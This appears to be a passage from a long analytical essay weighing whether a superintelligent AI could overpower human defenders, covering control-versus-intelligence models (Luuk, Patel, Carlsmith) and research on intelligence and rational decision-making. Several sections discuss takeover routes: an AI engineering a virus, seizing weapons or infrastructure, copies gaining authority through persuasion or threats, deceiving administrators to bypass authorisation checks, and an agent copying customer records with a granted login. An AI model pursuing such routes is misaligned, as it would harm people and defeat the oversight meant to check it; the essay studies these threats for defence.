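Adam Elkus makes a related argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). A machine without a body depends on other people to act for it, and other people are the greatest source of what the military theorist Clausewitz called friction. Vladimir Putin, for example, planned the invasion of Ukraine largely alone. He relied on informants and officers who had reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear, and he badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. A machine that manipulated people through the internet would also encounter hucksters, liars and fake data. Elkus objects that the catastrophe stories treat human folly as a help to the machine and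 never as an obstacle, though he doesn't think this decisively refutes them.

### Killing is easier than controlling

Readers mainly replied that Hanania had given the machine a harder job than it needed, because it wouldn't have to govern people to get them out of the way. Several suggested that it might engineer a virus. In his response, Hanania added that it might gain control of nuclear weapons or break into critical infrastructure, and that only one such method has to work. Another commenter pointed out that a driver can get from Los Angeles to New York without modelling what every other motorist will do. Similarly, a president who orders a nuclear strike doesn't need to understand the people it will kill.

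Hanania largely conceded. He had thought complexity theory was a useful way to look at the problem, "but that seems wrong now". He instead adopted an argument that Pinker had made in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Scientific progress depends on experiments, and particle accelerators, laboratories and clinical trials take time to produce data, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. If a machine has to do research to find the best way of killing people, it can't do all of that by thinking, and that "at least buys some time".

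The claim that a machine would be slow to do harm is much weaker than the claim that it would be unable to. Besides gaining time, though, the defender has a better chance of noticing the machine's preparations. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that research and manufacturing can require a lot of infrastructure, which is hard to hide. A machine that needs a laboratory needs suppliers, deliveries and probably staff, any of which might lead to its discovery. None of this applies if the means of doing harm already exist and the machine only has to get access to them.

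Other readers stressed speed. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience each second as more than eleven days, so it could prepare every sentence of a conversation at leisure. Hanania wrote that he didn't know how to think about this, and quoted Pinker's answer. Besides the point about experiments, Pinker argues that there are so many possible scientific theories that searching them a thousand times faster would barely help, so progress also depends on the quality of the thinking. Both points are about scientific discovery. Speed would still be a great advantage in an argument, a negotiation or an attack on a computer network, where the other side reacts quickly and most of the time is spent thinking.

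### Where the returns run out

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, generalizes Pinker's argument in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He borrows from economics the idea that more of one input adds very little when another has run out. An air force with no planes left, for example, gains very little by recruiting more pilots. Amodei proposes asking what a task needs besides intelligence, and which of those things runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

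Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model how physical means limit what intelligence can produce. Their subject is wages, but the reasoning also applies here. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, and treat the two as *complements*, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. In a simple formula of the same family, output is 2*PI*/(*P* + *I*), where *P* is the amount of physical means and *I* the amount of intelligence. With *P* fixed at 1, raising *I* from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to about 1.8, and raising *I* to a billion still leaves output just under 2.

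The result depends entirely on the assumption that the two are complements. If more of one can easily make up for a lack of the other, Kording and Marinescu find no such ceiling. In a contest with a state, how well a machine's intelligence can make up for a lack of soldiers, factories and legal authority probably varies by field. Skill at finding software flaws can substitute fairly well for a password, but it is hard to see what could substitute for an army in holding a city.

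In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one participant doubts that anyone can be confident that the bottlenecks Amodei describes can't be sped up or bypassed. Amodei himself puts the point of diminishing returns to intelligence very high. In an interview quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubts that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at the tasks he discusses than 100 million geniuses. Even if he is right, 100 million hostile geniuses could still be a serious threat to a state.

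Hanania's claim about hard problems has a similar weakness, because he infers the limit from what people can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of the claim in *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because much of the error in these tasks is unavoidable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. An estimate of the limit of forecasting based only on professional pundits would have been too low, since selected amateurs later beat the pundits and teams using simple software did better still. Problems that seem too hard can also become solvable quickly. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the simulated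 network where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) asks how much *headroom* a task has, meaning room for improvement above what humans already do. Noughts and crosses has none, since a careful person never loses. Weather forecasting may have little, because weather is chaotic. In competitive tasks, though, an improvement is valuable if it puts an agent ahead of its opponent, however small the improvement is and however good both sides already are. Diminishing returns in general knowledge or productivity therefore don't imply diminishing returns in a fight.

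### Authority, cooperation and copies

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questions whether intelligence is the main source of power. He recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to replied that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point. He adds that "the physicists are not running the world," so if intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it.

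Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Games like Go mislead us about power because their designers stripped out everything except strategic reasoning. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world.

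This helps to explain why a government can usually deal with a brilliant criminal. The criminal is one person against many detectives, judges and prison guards, who don't have to be brilliant. But one reader replied that Patel's contrast between an individual and a group doesn't hold for software. A single AI is a collective, the reader argued, because it can copy itself and pass on its memories, and AIs can communicate with each other more easily than with people. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even a million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, though Amodei adds that slow responses from the physical world or from other software may hold them back.

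Copying an AI supplies workers who don't need to be recruited. It does less to provide authority, because a million copies without a login have no more access than one. The copies would have to get authority from people, and Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways they might try. Companies may also grant it willingly. If a firm gives its AI agents control of purchasing and payroll because they do the work well, it has given them some of the power Patel describes, without anyone scheming.

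Copies of an AI do not necessarily cooperate. They share a goal if they all want more paperclips in the world, but they are rivals with identical abilities if each wants the highest score for itself. Carlsmith expects that AIs seeking power would compete with one another as well as with people. Patel's argument is good evidence against a lone genius overpowering a state, but it doesn't show what a large group of cooperating copies could do, particularly after people have given them jobs.

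### Humans and other species

Many people who fear superintelligence compare our position with that of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide whether chimpanzees survive because people are more intelligent. If we build machines that exceed us as we exceed chimpanzees, the argument goes, the machines will decide whether we survive. Nobody seems to need to explain how the machines would do it, since a chimpanzee couldn't have predicted rifles or logging permits either. This argument from the capability gap holds that if the gap is large enough, the less capable side loses whatever it tries.

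Someone who thinks intelligent defenders will stop AI threats could use the argument that a far more intelligent AI would defeat its opponents. If a large enough gap in intelligence decides the outcome, a defender far more intelligent than the threat should win just as surely.

Carlsmith takes AI risk seriously. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Yet he calls the species comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Grace makes the same point about elephants and gnats. So a large gap in intelligence between two species can last for millions of years without giving the more intelligent one any control over the other. Humans may be above some threshold that chimpanzees and elephants are below, but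 then the threshold, rather than the size of the gap, would explain human dominance.

Carlsmith's more important reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train an AI, what to connect it to and when to switch it on. How much this protects people depends on how well training works.

The third objection is that humans didn't become powerful through individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Bob's advantage comes from discoveries that people shared and saved up over thousands of years, and from institutions that let millions of strangers coordinate. Carlsmith likewise notes that a single human with no education or help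 would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

If this is right, we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than the cleverest person to match what whole societies do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Carlsmith makes the general point that being able to beat the best individual doesn't imply being able to beat the best organisations when they have the best technology, including AI that works for them.

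The objection refutes the simple version of the species argument, but it is less reassuring than it first seems. Unlike Alice, an AI has read much of what humanity has written down, and Grace guesses that AIs will be better than people at absorbing that record and at coordinating. But an AI may lack knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as the habits of a workforce or the know-how built into a factory. It may also lack the social standing that lets Bob use what his society offers, for example by owning property, signing contracts and voting. Grace points out that people may choose not to give AIs these things, in which case being clever might get them rather little.

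Learning from culture also takes intelligence. Carlsmith counts learning, communicating and cooperating as part of intelligence, and says that humans became powerful by using these abilities together with the culture and technology they inherited. The two explanations of human power are therefore less opposed than they look. Intelligence and accumulated knowledge each make the other more useful, and an agent with much of one and none of the other can do very little.

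### Luuk's model of intelligence as search

In November 2026 the biologist Hendrik Luuk published a model that builds on this multiplication. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives an agent three scores between 0 and 1: *I* for intelligence, *K* for relevant knowledge and *C* for control, meaning the actions that the agent is able and permitted to take. Its competence is

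*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

The first term is what the agent achieves by discovering new things, the second by following known procedures, and the third through control alone, as a foolish dictator can. With no control, all three terms are zero. Suppose an agent has *K* = 0.1 and *C* = 0.1. Raising its intelligence from 0 to 1 raises its competence from 0.11 to 0.12. If its intelligence stays at 0 and its control doubles instead, its competence rises to 0.22.

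The formula assumes that control matters more than intelligence, so it can't count as evidence for that claim. Since no score exceeds 1, the first term can never be larger than the second, nor the second larger than the third, so discovery never accounts for more than a third of the total. Luuk acknowledges that the sum is an accounting device and not a calibrated law. The formula also describes a single moment, while people worry that an agent will use its intelligence to gain knowledge and control. Luuk treats that process separately, as a search.

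Imagine an agent looking for a way to do something new. At each step it has a pool of hypotheses, and a share *r* of them are productive, meaning that testing one would bring progress. Intelligence, *b*, is the probability that the agent sees which productive hypothesis is best and picks it. The rest of the time, with probability 1 − *b*, it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. The chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore

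*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*

With *b* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, the chance of making progress at each step is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. With *b* = 0.1, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The more intelligent agent is therefore about 4.8 times as likely to make progress (0.91/0.19). Every test takes the same time for both agents, so the more intelligent one also finds its next productive hypothesis 4.8 times as fast on average. The last column of the table compares the more intelligent agent with a nearly random searcher, whose *b* is 0.0009.

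| Productive share *r* | Chance at *b* = 0.9 | Chance at *b* = 0.1 | Advantage over *b* = 0.1 | Advantage over *b* = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.1 | 91% | 19% | 4.8 times | 9.0 times |
| 0.01 | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 times | 83 times |
| 0.001 | 90.01% | 10.09% | 8.9 times | 474 times |
| Approaching 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 times | 1,000 times |

A fool does nearly as well as a genius when most hypotheses are productive, which is Hanania's point about easy problems. When hardly any are productive, random picks almost never succeed, and the genius's advantage approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9, which it can't exceed however difficult the task.

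Luuk's model contradicts Hanania on hard problems. In the model, intelligence is most valuable where good ideas are rarest, while Hanania thinks very hard problems defeat everyone equally. Luuk and Hanania mean different things by "hard". In the model, a productive hypothesis exists, and the clever agent sees it 90% of the time even if only one hypothesis in a billion is productive. In Hanania's example of Xi Jinping and the Kansas City Chiefs, there may be no productive hypothesis to find.

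Luuk then simulated the search. Each simulated world had 100 real hypotheses and a varying number of decoys that led nowhere. An agent could test some of the real hypotheses only after confirming others. He ran each of six scenarios 100 times at five levels of intelligence, and measured how long each agent took to make all the progress available to it. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones.

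| Scenario | Time at *b* = 0.1 | Time at *b* = 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no decoys | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge already available, 3 decoys per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, little knowledge, 9 decoys per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, little knowledge, 9 decoys per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
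| The same, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the scenarios with authorisation, ten of the hypotheses that unlock the most others need someone's approval. Testing them takes 20 times as long in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical one. In the digital case, the intelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one falls from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Authorisation makes the intelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary one only 1.6 times as long, because the ordinary agent was already wasting most of its time on decoys. Luuk concludes that such checks hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately.

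That is true of the ratio, but the intelligent agent's lead in units of time grows from about 80 to about 95. Whether the checks help depends on how fast the defender is. If the defender needs 40 units to notice the attack and respond, an agent that finishes in 10.5 wins before the defender can react, but one that needs 51.5 does not. The checks are valuable because they make the attack take longer than the defence needs to respond, which would be useful even if they slowed every agent equally.

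### How far to trust the model

The ceiling of 9 follows from the scale and is not a discovery about intelligence. An agent with *b* = 0.1 picks the best hypothesis one time in ten by insight alone. No agent can do better than ten times in ten, so none could beat it by a factor of more than ten. Luuk reports that raising *b* from 0.9 to 1 made the agent at most 1.12 times as fast and takes this as a sign that further cleverness would add little, but this result also follows from putting the top of the scale at 1.

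The ceiling depends on how capable the weaker agent is. Against the near-random searcher it is 1,000, and the largest advantage in the simulations was 82.4 times. Against an agent with no insight there is no ceiling, because that agent's chance of success is *r*, which can be as small as we like. So what the model implies about superintelligence depends on how often humans see the best hypothesis straight away, and we can't get that value from the model. One time in ten may be too low for a competent engineer fixing a familiar fault, and much too high for somebody designing an unfamiliar weapon or looking for a flaw in software that experts have already checked.

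Several other assumptions favour Luuk's conclusion. In his model, a test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is, though a more intelligent agent might invent a quicker test or learn more from each one. He calls the fixed test time the model's strongest structural commitment and acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster. He answers that the instruments would themselves need testing, but that would limit only how soon they could help, not how much. All the agents also eventually make roughly the same discoveries, so intelligence affects only how soon they make them. In reality, a less intelligent agent might never think of the right hypothesis.

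In the model, authorisation is always granted after a wait. A real administrator can refuse, which would make the checks stronger than they are in the model, but a real attacker can deceive the administrator or find a way around the check, which would make them weaker. Luuk accepts that if every complex system has some flaw giving access to critical controls, and a superintelligence would find it, then restricting control is ultimately futile and only giving the AI the right goals would help. But he denies that superintelligence implies this, because the agent would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to do so before anyone reacted.

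He also concedes that his argument is weakest where everything is digital, because an agent can run experiments there at computer speed. This is a large concession at the end of 2026, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in AISI's entirely digital test, though no defenders were on duty. The case for slow, physical bottlenecks is good for new weapons and new materials, but for attacks on computer systems it depends on whether someone has put a check in place.

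### The same limits for a clever defender

Most of these arguments are meant to show that a clever threat is less dangerous than it seems, but they apply just as much to a clever defender. If a machine can't trust its simulation of a government until it has tested it against the real one, a government can't fully trust its simulation of the machine either. Adding a brilliant security analyst doesn't help if the analyst lacks permission to disconnect the server, just as adding pilots doesn't help without planes.

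Luuk's figures show how a more intelligent defender can be far slower than a much less intelligent attacker. Suppose the defender, with *b* = 0.9, has to work in the physical world, perhaps to develop a treatment or replace damaged equipment, while the attacker, with *b* = 0.1, works on computers. The defender takes 979 units of time and the attacker takes 90.3, so the attacker finishes almost eleven times as fast. This comparison is only an illustration, because Luuk didn't design the scenarios as a contest and they differ in more than speed.

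In a sense, defenders also find it easier to kill than to control. A state can cut the power to a data centre without understanding the plans of the AI inside. But it has to know which data centre the AI is in, and it has to be willing to cut off the other customers too, a constraint that doesn't apply to an attacker who doesn't care what else breaks.

Defenders usually have the advantage because they have more control, which Patel and Luuk put ahead of intelligence. States and companies own the buildings, employ the guards and decide who gets a password. Carlsmith also notes that by the time AIs are capable enough to seek power, defenders should have better AI tools of their own. These are good reasons to expect people to stop many threats, but the advantage disappears wherever the defender has given control away. For example, a company's bookkeeping agent might copy customer records using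 a login the company gave it. A far more intelligent monitor that can only write reports would have to find an employee who can cancel that login.

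## Highly intelligent people and how well they reason and decide

Even a defender with every password can misread the evidence or choose the wrong response. Psychologists have measured how well intelligent people avoid these mistakes, and economists have studied how well they do in games and how much they earn. Most of this research bears on the version of the claim in which the defender is human.

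### What the tests measure

Intelligence tests consist of problems that require reasoning but little specialised knowledge. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of geometric patterns with one missing and picks the pattern that completes it. In other tests, they pick the number that continues a series, or the group of letters that breaks the rule the rest follow. People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common *general intelligence*.

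An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people. The average is 100, and the *standard deviation*, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points on most tests. Someone two standard deviations above average has an IQ of 130 and outscores nearly 98% of people.

Tests of *rational thinking* instead measure whether people hold beliefs that fit the evidence and choose actions that serve their goals. The problems usually have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, so the problem mostly tests whether people check the first answer that comes to mind.

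### How closely rationality follows intelligence

Researchers disagree about how closely intelligence is related to good reasoning and decision-making. They measure the relationship with a *correlation*, which is 0 if you can't use a person's score on one test to predict their score on the other, and 1 if you can predict it exactly.

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many thinking biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included the sunk-cost effect (continuing something because of the money, time or effort already put into it) and myside bias (judging evidence in favour of one's own side).

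In a test of myside bias by two psychologists, participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash. 78.4% of them thought the United States should ban it. A second group read the same figures about an American car, the Ford Explorer, which was the car they actually described. Only 51.4% of this group thought Germany should ban it. Participants above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it. The psychologists also examined 15 issues on which people's beliefs tended to favour their own habits or loyalties. Smokers, for example, were less willing to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The more intelligent half of the participants was no less biased on any of the 15.

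Most participants in these studies were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and a narrow range makes correlations smaller. But several of the correlations were zero, which is surprising even among students.

The design of the experiments probably explains much of the result. Each person in the car experiment saw only one version, so they had no hint that the experiment was about the car's nationality. More intelligent people do better on tasks that warn them to set their beliefs aside. For example, a logic puzzle might tell people to assume that two premises are true, one of them absurd, and ask whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows. Stanovich and West's explanation is that intelligence helps people override a tempting answer once they realise they need to, but does little to help them realise it. If so, intelligence would help a defender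 more with reasoning than with noticing, two of the five steps a defender has to get through.

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) found a much closer link in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*. They gave 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had been to college, ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. One rationality test showed participants cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, and a rule that any card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. They had to choose the two cards that would show whether the rule was true. The answer is A and 7, but people often choose the 4, which can fit the rule but can't refute it. Another test described Linda, a stereotypical feminist activist, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely,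 since it includes the second. A third described someone drawn at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men, in terms that suggested a man.

Participants did worse on these tests than they would have by guessing. They solved an average of 0.74 of the ten card problems, while picking two cards at random would solve about 1.7. They averaged 2.33 correct answers on the seven problems like Linda's, and they would have averaged 3.5 by tossing a coin. On the third test they chose correctly 37% of the time. Errors like these come from a shared tendency towards the wrong answer, so taking a majority vote would produce even more errors.

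Burgoyne and colleagues then estimated *latent variables*, which capture what a set of tests has in common and leave out most of the chance error in each one. Latent intelligence and latent rationality correlated at 0.54. Removing chance error makes a large difference. Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.33 with the test about the 996 women, but the tests' reliabilities, the shares of the variation in scores that are not due to chance, were 0.81 and 0.46. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, and 0.33/√(0.81 × 0.46) is also 0.54.

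Part of the link between intelligence and rationality came from *attention control*, the ability to keep hold of a goal and suppress an automatic response. One test flashes an asterisk on one side of the screen and a letter on the other, and the participant has to resist looking at the asterisk. When Burgoyne and colleagues accounted for attention control, the correlation between rationality and *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve novel problems, fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

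On the fourth rationality test, participants who did better on everything else gave answers further from the right ones, and Burgoyne and colleagues left the test out of the latent variable. Its questions included how likely a patient is to have skin cancer after a positive test, if 1% of people have it and the test is 99.5% accurate. Among 10,000 people, about 99.5 of the 100 with cancer would test positive, and so would 49.5 of the 9,900 without it, so the answer is 99.5/149, or 67%. One possible reason for the result is that someone who reads the question carefully and answers 99.5% is 33 points out, while someone who guesses 50% is only 17 points out. Whatever the reason, rationality may not be a single skill, in which case no single number can describe how closely it follows intelligence.

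Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Stanovich's group, in the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, puts the correlations between intelligence and single tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. The last two rows of the table come from earlier studies that Burgoyne and colleagues cite.

| Measure of reasoning | Measure of ability | Correlation |
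|---|---|---|
| Myside bias in the car experiment | Intelligence above or below the median | None |
| Single tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning | Various | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Latent rationality, from three tests | Latent intelligence, from ten tests | 0.54 |
| An inventory of decision-making competence | Raven's matrices | 0.61 |
| The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, with 20 subtests | A short test of vocabulary and analogies | 0.70 |

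Stanovich and colleagues designed the assessment in the last row to measure what intelligence tests miss, yet it has the highest correlation in the table. The psychologist Timothy Bates gave twins an intelligence test and a rationality test, and compared several models of how the two abilities are related (*Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*). Dolan (2025) writes in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that the results suggest irrationality might simply be another way of measuring lower intelligence.

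That is hard to reconcile with the car experiment, unless "rationality" covers only problems that people recognise as problems. An analyst who opens a file labelled "suspected intrusion" is much like someone taking one of these tests, but an analyst reading a routine report from a system they recommended buying is closer to the participants who judged the Ford Explorer.

### What a correlation buys

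Suppose that intelligence and decision quality both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, and that we measure each in standard deviations from its average. If the correlation between them is *r*, someone whose intelligence is *z* has an expected decision quality of *rz*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²) around it. The chance that this person beats the average person's decision quality is the share of a normal distribution that lies below

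*rz*/√(1 − *r*²)

For someone with an IQ of 130, *z* is 2. If *r* is 0.3, the formula gives 0.6/0.954 = 0.63, and the chance is 74%, the share of a normal distribution below that point. If *r* is 0.6, the formula gives 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, and the chance is 93%.

The comparison in the table's third column is harder because it is with a randomly chosen person of average intelligence, who may happen to be a very good decision-maker. The last column gives the intelligence needed to beat average decision quality 99% of the time.

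| Correlation | IQ 130 beats average decision quality | IQ 130 beats a random person of IQ 100 | Intelligence needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 74% | 67% | 7.4 standard deviations above average |
| 0.54 | 90% | 82% | 3.6 standard deviations above average |
| 0.6 | 93% | 86% | 3.1 standard deviations above average |

About one person in a thousand is at least 3.1 standard deviations above average, and we wouldn't expect anyone alive to be 7.4 above. So even if the correlation is at the high end of what research has found, a defender needs exceptional intelligence to outdo the average 99% of the time. Outdoing the average may not be enough either. The average participant in Burgoyne and colleagues' study solved fewer than one card problem in ten, so someone could do much better and still get most of them wrong.

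Which row to use also depends on the number of decisions. A latent correlation describes people's underlying skill, with the luck of individual answers removed. Over hundreds of decisions, that skill will show in a person's total. Luck matters much more in a single decision, so the lower correlations are a better guide there.

### Politically charged data

Intelligence might even make people better at favouring their own side. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 1,111 Americans. Some participants saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. The rash improved in 223 patients who used the cream and got worse in 75. Among patients who didn't use it, the rash improved in 107 and got worse in 21. The cream did harm, since 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others. Many people look at the 223 and conclude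 that the cream works, but participants with high *numeracy*, or skill with numbers, were more likely to read the results correctly.

Other participants saw the same numbers, now labelled as comparing crime in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with crime in cities that had not. The right answer favoured the ban in one version but not in the other. People were more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. The difference in accuracy was about 25 percentage points among the least numerate and about 45 among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people check the figures carefully when the obvious reading conflicts with their politics, and otherwise accept it.

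The finding became famous, but the part about the most numerate people has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) failed to reproduce it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand did not find it either in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). Another team tried a modified version with 746 people in Western Europe, fewer than planned, using data about immigration. Participants again reasoned less well when the evidence went against their politics, but the team found no sign that this effect was stronger among the highly numerate.

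So skill with numbers probably doesn't make people more partisan, but it doesn't seem to make them less partisan either, which agrees with the work on myside bias. Defenders can be biased towards their own side too. For example, the executive who decided to deploy an AI agent has a reason to read ambiguous logs as harmless, and a high IQ is unlikely to remove that bias.

### Forecasting world events

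Forecasting tournaments are closer to real decisions than laboratory puzzles, which take a few minutes and have known answers. Tournament questions are about real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. From 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran tournaments on questions such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. The most successful team was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped to lead.

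*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 volunteers made on 199 events. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and scores on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test, was about 0.23. How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of about 0.49. Training in probability and working in a team also improved accuracy.

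The comparison slightly understates the importance of intelligence. The volunteers were already well above average, which narrows the range, and frequent updating improves a score almost automatically because later forecasts can use later news. But a defender can use later news too. A moderately clever person who checks the logs every hour may well catch something that a brilliant person who checks them only on Mondays would miss, and an employer can require frequent checks, unlike intelligence.

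### Strategic games

Participants in the studies above did not face an opponent. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) had 780 students play a guessing game against each other in groups of three. Each player picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to 70% of the group's average won $6.

If your two opponents both pick 50, your best choice is about 30. If they expect that and pick 30, your best choice is about 18, and if they expect that too and pick 18, it is about 11. The reasoning ends at 0, the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. But to do well, a player has to be just one step ahead of the opponents, so 0 is a bad choice against people who haven't reasoned that far. If the others pick 50 and 40, for example, a player who picks 0 brings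 the average down to 30. The target is then 21, and the player who picked 40 wins.

Gill and Prowse first gave the students a 60-question Raven's test and used the scores to split each session's students into a more able and a less able half. Players knew which half each member of their group came from. Each group of three then played ten rounds together, seeing the results as they went. In the last two rounds, all three players picked 0 in 29% of cases in groups of more able players, 15% in mixed groups and 13% in groups of less able players.

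The able players also earned substantially more, though reaching 0 isn't the same as winning. They reasoned further ahead on average against other able players, while the less able didn't adjust to their opponents. Gill and Prowse fitted a model to the data and estimated that less able players in mixed groups earned $7.75 less than they could have with the best available strategy. Able players fell short by about $4.60. The average player won $20 in all. Agreeable and emotionally stable players also learned faster, but ability had about a 75% larger effect on behaviour than character did.

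This is good evidence that intelligence helps in a contest, even when the comparison is only between the top and bottom halves of a group of students. It helps people learn how a particular opponent thinks, and the game gave them ten rounds at $6 each to do so. Someone defending against a new kind of attack may get only one round. Attackers can also benefit from this kind of learning. If they can probe a system repeatedly without the defender noticing, only they get to practice.

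### Getting other people to follow

A defender who has reached the right conclusion often has to persuade others to act on it, and here very high intelligence may be a handicap. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a theory of why. People follow someone cleverer than themselves, but only up to a gap of about one standard deviation, beyond which they stop understanding what the leader is talking about. People who are cleverer than the leader become critics. For a leader *z* standard deviations above the group's average, the share who follow minus the share who criticise is

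[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of the group that scores below *z*. At half a standard deviation above average, 38% follow and 31% criticise, a balance of 7 points. At 1.2 standard deviations the balance reaches its peak of 19 points. At 2 it is back down to 11, because although hardly anyone can criticise the leader, only 14% are close enough to follow.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the theory on 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. Followers, colleagues and superiors rated how the managers led. The theory predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of about 124, since the people the managers led probably averaged about 106. Ratings actually peaked at about 120, and by 128, higher intelligence went with lower ratings.

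Only 171 of the managers had IQ scores, so the downward part of the curve depends on a small number of very clever people. The ratings also measure how leaders seemed, not how well their decisions turned out. Antonakis and colleagues mention research on American presidents in which the most brilliant performed best in office but had won by the narrowest margins. How a defender comes across can still decide the outcome, though, because a security analyst who is right about the bookkeeping agent but whom nobody can understand may not get the login cancelled in time.

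### Whether the benefits level off

If Hanania is right that returns to intelligence run out, we might expect to see it among the most successful people. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test taken at 18 or 19. Men who earned more had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), ability also didn't explain differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament.

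Marko Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) repeated the analysis with test scores from Finnish conscripts. It found nearly the same pattern as in Sweden for the lower 90% of earners but the opposite at the top, where ability rose more and more steeply. The Swedish test used a nine-point scale whose highest grade starts at an IQ of roughly 126, so it can't distinguish between men above that level. But Terviö got much the same curve with a nine-point scale as with a finer one, which makes the scale an unlikely explanation for the difference between the countries, and he called that difference a mystery. His later work with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found that Norway resembled Finland, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country.

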